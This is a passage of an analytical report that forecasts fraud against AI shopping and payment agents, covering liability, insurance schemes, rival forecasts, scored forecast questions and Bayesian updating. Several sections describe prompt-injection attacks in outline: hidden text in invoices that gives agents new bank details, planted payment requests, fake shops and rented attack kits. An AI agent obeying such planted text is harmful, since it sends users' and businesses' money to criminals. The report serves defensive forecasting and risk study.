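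Total losses are harder to predict, because people who expect refunds will let their agents spend more. Suppose agents spend $10 billion a year when users are protected, and criminals take 10 cents of every $100, or $10 million in total. If users had to bear the losses, spending might be only $5 billion, and criminals would need to take 20 cents of every $100 to make as much. User liability therefore increases total fraud only if it raises the fraud rate enough to outweigh the drop in spending. It probably would where agents are already popular, since most users learn who pays only after a loss.

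How much a refund hurts the criminal also depends on where the money comes from. A refund from a bank's own funds leaves the criminal with the money, though it gives the bank a reason to prevent further fraud. A refund taken back from the seller's bank directly reduces the criminal's income, unless the criminal has already emptied the account. American Express can refund customers either way for many purchases, because it often serves as the bank for both the customer and the seller.

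### Insuring agents

Insurance could compensate users without waiting for the law. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026, researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller organisations proposed an Agentic Risk Standard, which would bring tools such as escrow and insurance to transactions by agents. In ordinary escrow, a neutral party holds the payment until the goods arrive. Escrow would hurt fake shops more than insurance would, because a criminal who didn't send the drill wouldn't get the money. But honest sellers would also have to wait until delivery to be paid.

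In the record-keeping system that Hua and colleagues built, the agent's provider also deposits money to back specific promises, such as never paying a shop outside an approved list. A user who thinks the agent has broken a promise pays a small bond and files a claim. The provider then has three days to send the agent's records to an independent verifier. If it doesn't, or if the records have changed, the user wins. Otherwise the verifier applies the promised rule to the records, and if the agent broke the rule, the system pays the user automatically.

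The system covers only promises that a program can check. If a fake shop gets onto the approved list, the agent breaks no promise by paying it, and the user receives nothing. When applied to the records in tests, the rules also wrongly found violations 6.7% of the time.

A weakness shared by many agents could exhaust the deposit. In an example from the paper, the provider deposits 1 ether (a cryptocurrency) and pays 0.1 ether per claim, which is enough for ten claims. If one planted instruction made a thousand customers' agents break the same promise, 990 customers would have to wait for the provider to add money.

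Insurance would also give criminals a new target. A dishonest customer could plant text on a web page, send their own agent to read it, and claim a payout when the agent broke its promise. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because they think an agent should keep its promises even when its user tries to trick it. But this fraud would let a criminal profit from prompt injection without a fake shop, a money mule or a victim who might complain to a bank.

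## Writing the forecast and keeping it up to date

Several organisations published forecasts about AI agents and fraud in 2026. Most are about criminals who use agents, not criminals who defraud them. None of the forecasts names an event, a deadline and a data source that would show whether it came true.

### What others predicted

In January 2026 the credit-reporting company Experian (2026) put "machine-to-machine mayhem" first among its five fraud threats for the year. It predicted that fraud would reach a tipping point and lead to major discussions and decisions about liability and regulation. Gerut (2026), in *Consumers lost $12.5 billion to fraud last year*, explains that the company was mainly worried about malicious bots hiding among the agents that shop for real customers.

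The predicted conversations about liability certainly took place. Banks issued the September warning that Revell reported, and in October Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan told customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer", according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, an article from the British security think tank RUSI. But this part of the forecast could hardly fail, because somebody was bound to discuss liability once millions of people had shopping agents. There have been fewer decisions about who pays. American Express promised to cover some agents' errors, but regulators have not settled the question.

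Experian didn't define a tipping point, and fraud was already growing quickly. Americans reported losing $15.9 billion in 2025, up 27% on 2024, after a 25% rise the year before (Apetrei, 2026, *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*). Another year of similar growth would bring the 2026 total to about $20 billion without any tipping point. Only a much larger figure would support the forecast, and even that wouldn't show that agents contributed to the increase.

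The fourth threat Experian forecast, cloned websites, came closer to what happened. The company expected people to type their passwords into these sites. In June, ChatGPT was also listing copies of the closed website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe brand. Experian sells fraud prevention, and says in its announcement that its products saved clients an estimated $19 billion in 2025.

Dave Gerry, the chief executive of Bugcrowd, told Axios in August that hackers would start to target agents instead of people, mostly inside companies, and that this would become the "No. 1 attack vector". He gave no date and named no ranking to check the claim against. A testable version might be that by 2028 hijacked agents will cause more of the break-ins that Cisco investigates than any other method. Identity-based attacks made up 60% of those cases in 2024, though some attacks on agents might fall into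 that category too. Only a few months have passed since Gerry made his prediction, and figures on consumer fraud couldn't refute it because it is mostly about companies. Bugcrowd sells security testing by outside hackers, so it gains if companies worry about their agents.

Police bodies want money and legal powers, even though they have no product to sell. INTERPOL (2026) announced a new task force alongside its fraud assessment. It expects fraud to "escalate significantly" over three to five years, according to Gulf News' *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442 billion in 2025*, but the forecast doesn't specify how large an increase would count as significant. INTERPOL also states that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable. If that is roughly right, criminals have a good reason to keep using AI to cheat people.

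Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), which also argues for better police access to data, predicts that criminals' use of agents will raise online fraud to "unprecedented levels", but that social engineering and human error will remain the weakest links. The second prediction is the closest to a rival forecast, because it would be wrong if criminals came to prefer agents as victims. British losses from authorised payment fraud rose by 23% in the first half of 2026, but that is consistent with almost any of these predictions.

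Britain's National Assessment Centre (2026) found that criminals were using generative AI more to improve existing frauds than to invent new ones. It calls wider use "almost certain", which in British intelligence reports conventionally means a probability of at least 95%. That probability is of limited use, though, because the Centre doesn't specify how much use must grow for the forecast to be correct.

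### Five questions that events can settle

To make "criminals will target agents" a forecast, someone has to decide in advance what would count. In these questions, a payment counts if the agent made it, whether or not the user approved it, but not if a person paid a fake shop themselves after following a chatbot's advice.

| Short name | What must happen | Who must report it |
|---|---|---|
| First thefts | Criminals take money from at least ten users of one consumer agent, excluding cryptocurrency | The agent's provider, a bank, a card network, the police, a regulator or a court |
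| Mass theft | One attack takes money from more than 1,000 users' agents, in any currency | The same |
| Rented kit | Somebody sells or rents a kit for making agents pay criminals or reveal payment details | Two research groups with different owners, each of which has examined the kit |
| Official figure | A national fraud report gives a separate figure for fraud against AI agents | The FBI, the Federal Trade Commission, UK Finance, the City of London Police or France's OSMP |
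| Liability rule | A final rule or formal guidance states who bears the loss when a criminal deceives a consumer's agent | A British, EU or American federal financial regulator |

Two of the questions start from the estimate of when an organised criminal trade will form, which has a central date of mid-2029 and a range of about one to twelve years after Muse's release. If there is a 10% chance of a date earlier than that range and a 10% chance of a later one, the trade has about a 20% chance of existing by the end of 2027 and a 55% chance by the end of 2029. Both figures assume that the trade eventually forms. If the chance of that is 80%, the figures fall to about 15% and 45%. The central date already takes account of the attacks of 2025 and 2026, so those attacks shouldn't raise the estimates again.

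The probabilities in the next table are this reference's own estimates. Each cell gives the figure for the end of 2027, then the end of 2029. The adjustments are in percentage points.

| Question | Past cases | Profit | Correlation | Defences and detection | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First thefts | 60%, 70% | +15, +20 | 0, 0 | −15, 0 | **60%, 90%** |
| Mass theft | 15%, 45% | 0, 0 | +5, +10 | −10, −20 | **10%, 35%** |
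| Rented kit | 15%, 45% | +10, +10 | +5, +10 | −5, −5 | **25%, 60%** |
| Official figure | 5%, 45% | 0, −10 | 0, +5 | 0, −10 | **5%, 30%** |
| Liability rule | 5%, 15% | 0, 0 | 0, +5 | +10, +35 | **15%, 55%** |

The adjustments are judgements, and a reasonable forecaster could differ from several of the results by 15 points. Writing down each adjustment separately at least shows which ones forecasters disagree about.

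**First thefts.** Fraud took hold in three of the five past cases and came to little in the other two, which suggests a starting estimate of about 60%, or somewhat higher over a longer period. Profit raises the estimate because fake shops already exist and can take an agent's money at almost no extra cost. Correlation doesn't change it, because fraud can reach ten victims without exploiting a weakness that many agents share. The estimate comes down for 2027 because users approve purchases and there are no records showing which payments an agent made. By 2029, more agents will probably pay without approval, and investigators will have had time to find a case.

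A mass theft of this size would probably need the suppliers of an organised trade. Profit doesn't change the estimate, because 1,000 losses of $200 would fill 20 receiving accounts at $10,000 each, which is feasible but not easy. Weaknesses shared across agents make a large count more likely. If 5% of agents comply, the attack needs to reach just over 20,000 of them, about a quarter of the visits that one large search-poisoning campaign drew. The estimate falls substantially because a provider may block the attack first, and because somebody has to count the victims and publish the number.

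Profit and correlation both raise the estimate for rented kits, because a working attack may take little effort to find and one kit can serve many buyers. But a provider can rent the kit too and block the attacks it contains, so the seller has to keep updating it. I'd also be cautious about 2027 because the National Assessment Centre dates phishing kits for digital wallets from 2023, about eight years after Apple Pay reached Britain.

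**Official figure.** The best precedent is the FBI's separate figure for crime involving AI, which appeared in April 2026 for the first time in the annual report's 25-year history, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. That was about three years and four months after ChatGPT's release. With the same delay after Muse's release, a comparable figure would appear in January 2030, so the starting estimate for 2029 is slightly below half.

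HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI's new category began with $893 million in losses, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion total. Losses from agents will probably be much smaller at first, which gives officials less reason to count them separately, though one very large attack could change their minds. The difficulty of detecting these losses also lowers the estimate. The FBI's figure comes from complaints that mention AI, and someone whose agent ordered a drill that never arrives may not think to mention the agent.

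The starting estimate for a liability rule covering AI agents is low, because British banks introduced instant transfers in 2008 but did not have to refund deceived customers until 2024. Many similar claims would add pressure for a rule. The largest adjustment is for work already under way, since The Payments Association expects British policy statements in 2027 or 2028. A short clarification might be enough. As RUSI explains, British law lets a customer consent to payments in advance, but the refund rule covers a criminal who deceives "a consumer", and nobody has said whether that includes the consumer's software. The policy statements could still leave this open.

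### The order in which scams may arrive

Existing methods will probably reach agents before new ones do, and cheap methods before expensive ones. A plausible order is:

1. Fake shops built for people also take payments from agents. BCG imagines criminals' own AI flooding search results with such shops, which would catch shopping agents even if nobody had aimed at them.
2. Sellers charge agents twice, invent fees or price goods just below a spending limit. These sellers may deliver the goods, so buyers have little reason to complain.
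3. Criminals plant requests for small payments, mostly where agents hold cryptocurrency. The fake $3 software licence was an early attempt.
4. Criminals send false invoices to small businesses whose agents pay bills. In RUSI's hypothetical case, an agent settles invoices below £1,000, and hidden text in one of them gives it new bank details.
5. Suppliers rent out kits that combine these methods.
6. Somebody attacks agents through a large marketplace or a popular add-on and reaches hundreds of thousands of them.

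Invoice fraud could move up this list. Business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a supplier or a manager to redirect a company's payment, cost Americans $3 billion in 2025, according to the IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre. That is about six times the $503 million lost when goods or payments never arrived. To target AI agents, criminals who already send false invoices would need to change little except the wording. They would also need bank accounts to receive the money, and enough businesses that let an agent make transfers on its own.

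### Signs to watch

A useful sign is one that would be much more likely if the forecast event were coming than if it weren't.

| Sign | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|
| A major provider lets agents pay unfamiliar sellers without approval by default | Raises first thefts and mass theft strongly |
| Popular agents begin to pay by instant transfer or cryptocurrency | Raises first thefts and mass theft, because banks can reverse fewer payments |
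| A criminal forum lists text that works on a named shopping agent, with buyers' reviews | Raises rented kit strongly and mass theft somewhat |
| Buyers on such forums complain that attacks stop working within days | Lowers mass theft; raises rented kit, since somebody is selling |
| Attacks on the strongest model stop working on rival models in new public tests | Lowers mass theft |
| Rival providers agree to share working attacks with each other | Lowers mass theft |
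| Card networks add a code that marks disputed purchases by agents | Raises official figure; no evidence of more crime |
| Agents make a larger share of shop visits | Raises first thefts slightly |
| Researchers find more hidden instructions that don't ask for money | Almost no effect |
| Agents' spending passes $5 billion a year with no confirmed theft | Lowers everything except liability rule |

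Some of these numbers are already available. RUSI reports that the share of searches coming from AI agents at the British department store John Lewis rose from 0.3% to 2.5% within a year. Because these are searches rather than purchases, this alone should change the estimates very little.

### Changing a probability

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that criminals are already renting out a kit for attacking AI agents. Then a buyer on a criminal forum demands a refund for one. The forecaster judges that such a post has a 40% chance of appearing if the kit exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't, perhaps because somebody is joking or selling an empty file. The post is therefore four times as likely if the kit exists.

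In 100 situations like this one, the kit would exist in 20, and the post would appear in 8 of those. The post would also appear in 8 of the 80 situations where the kit doesn't exist. Half of the 16 posts would come from situations where the kit exists, so the new probability that it exists is 50%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

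new odds = old odds × how many times as likely the sign is if the claim is true

The old odds are 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4 gives 1, which is a probability of 50%.

The absence of a post is also evidence, if somebody was looking for one. If no post appears, the kit exists in 12 of the 84 remaining situations, so the probability falls from 20% to 14%. If a forecaster raises the estimate after each alarming report but never lowers it in quiet months, the estimate will end up too high.

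### Scoring the result

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Suppose that by the end of 2027 somebody has confirmed the first thefts and none of the other four events has happened.

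| Question | Estimate | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thefts | 0.60 | 1 | 0.1600 |
| Mass theft | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Rented kit | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Official figure | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Liability rule | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Average | | | 0.0515 |

Someone who had answered 80% to every question would score 0.52, and someone who had answered 0% to every question would score 0.20. But the starting estimates from past cases would score 0.042, so in this outcome the later reasoning about profit, correlation and defences would have made the forecast slightly worse. Forecasters should keep their starting estimates so they can make this comparison.

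Five questions are too few to prove much. Even if all five probabilities for 2027 were exactly right, the score would average about 0.14 over many repetitions, so a score of 0.05 would be partly luck. The questions are also related, since a good kit would make a mass theft more likely. A forecaster can learn more by adding smaller questions that resolve every few months, such as whether a named provider will drop its approval step by June.

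### Mistakes that would spoil the record

The easiest mistake is to count attempts as losses. The largest web search for planted instructions found 15,387 of them, none of which counts as a theft. A forecaster who relied on PYMNTS's inaccurate headline about researchers tricking agents might also mistake that test for the first thefts.

Figures for "AI fraud" can be misread in a similar way. According to the City of London Police, reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 to 956 in a year, and losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The typical cases involved fake celebrity videos and cloned voices, not fraud against AI agents. The rise may also partly reflect victims' growing awareness of AI.

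One incident or estimate can also look like several when different sources repeat it. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimated that scams cost victims $442 billion in 2025. BCG repeats the figure, Gulf News attributes it to INTERPOL's assessment, and PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026) gives two versions, one in the title and one in the summary. INTERPOL called it only "one estimate", as Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* reports. Evidence about agents can overlap in the same way. RUSI and National Trading Standards both draw on Ask Silver for their accounts of AI assistants recommending fake shops. If the forecaster in the refund example counted a second article about the same forum post as new evidence, they would raise the probability from 50% to 80% without having learned anything new.

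Companies that sell defences produce much of the evidence, so it is better to give their reports less weight than to ignore them, which would leave a forecaster with very little. If a seller's warning is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it raises a 20% estimate to 33%, whereas a warning four times as likely would raise it to 50%. Samples, web addresses or payment records that outsiders can check justify a larger change.

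Losses that nobody notices are the hardest to allow for. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI's figures for AI may be too low. Researchers could avoid relying on victims' reports by giving popular agents ordinary shopping tasks on the open web every month, with a small budget of real money, and counting how often the money goes to a fake shop. Until somebody does this, a forecaster should record an unconfirmed theft as "not confirmed" rather than "did not happen".
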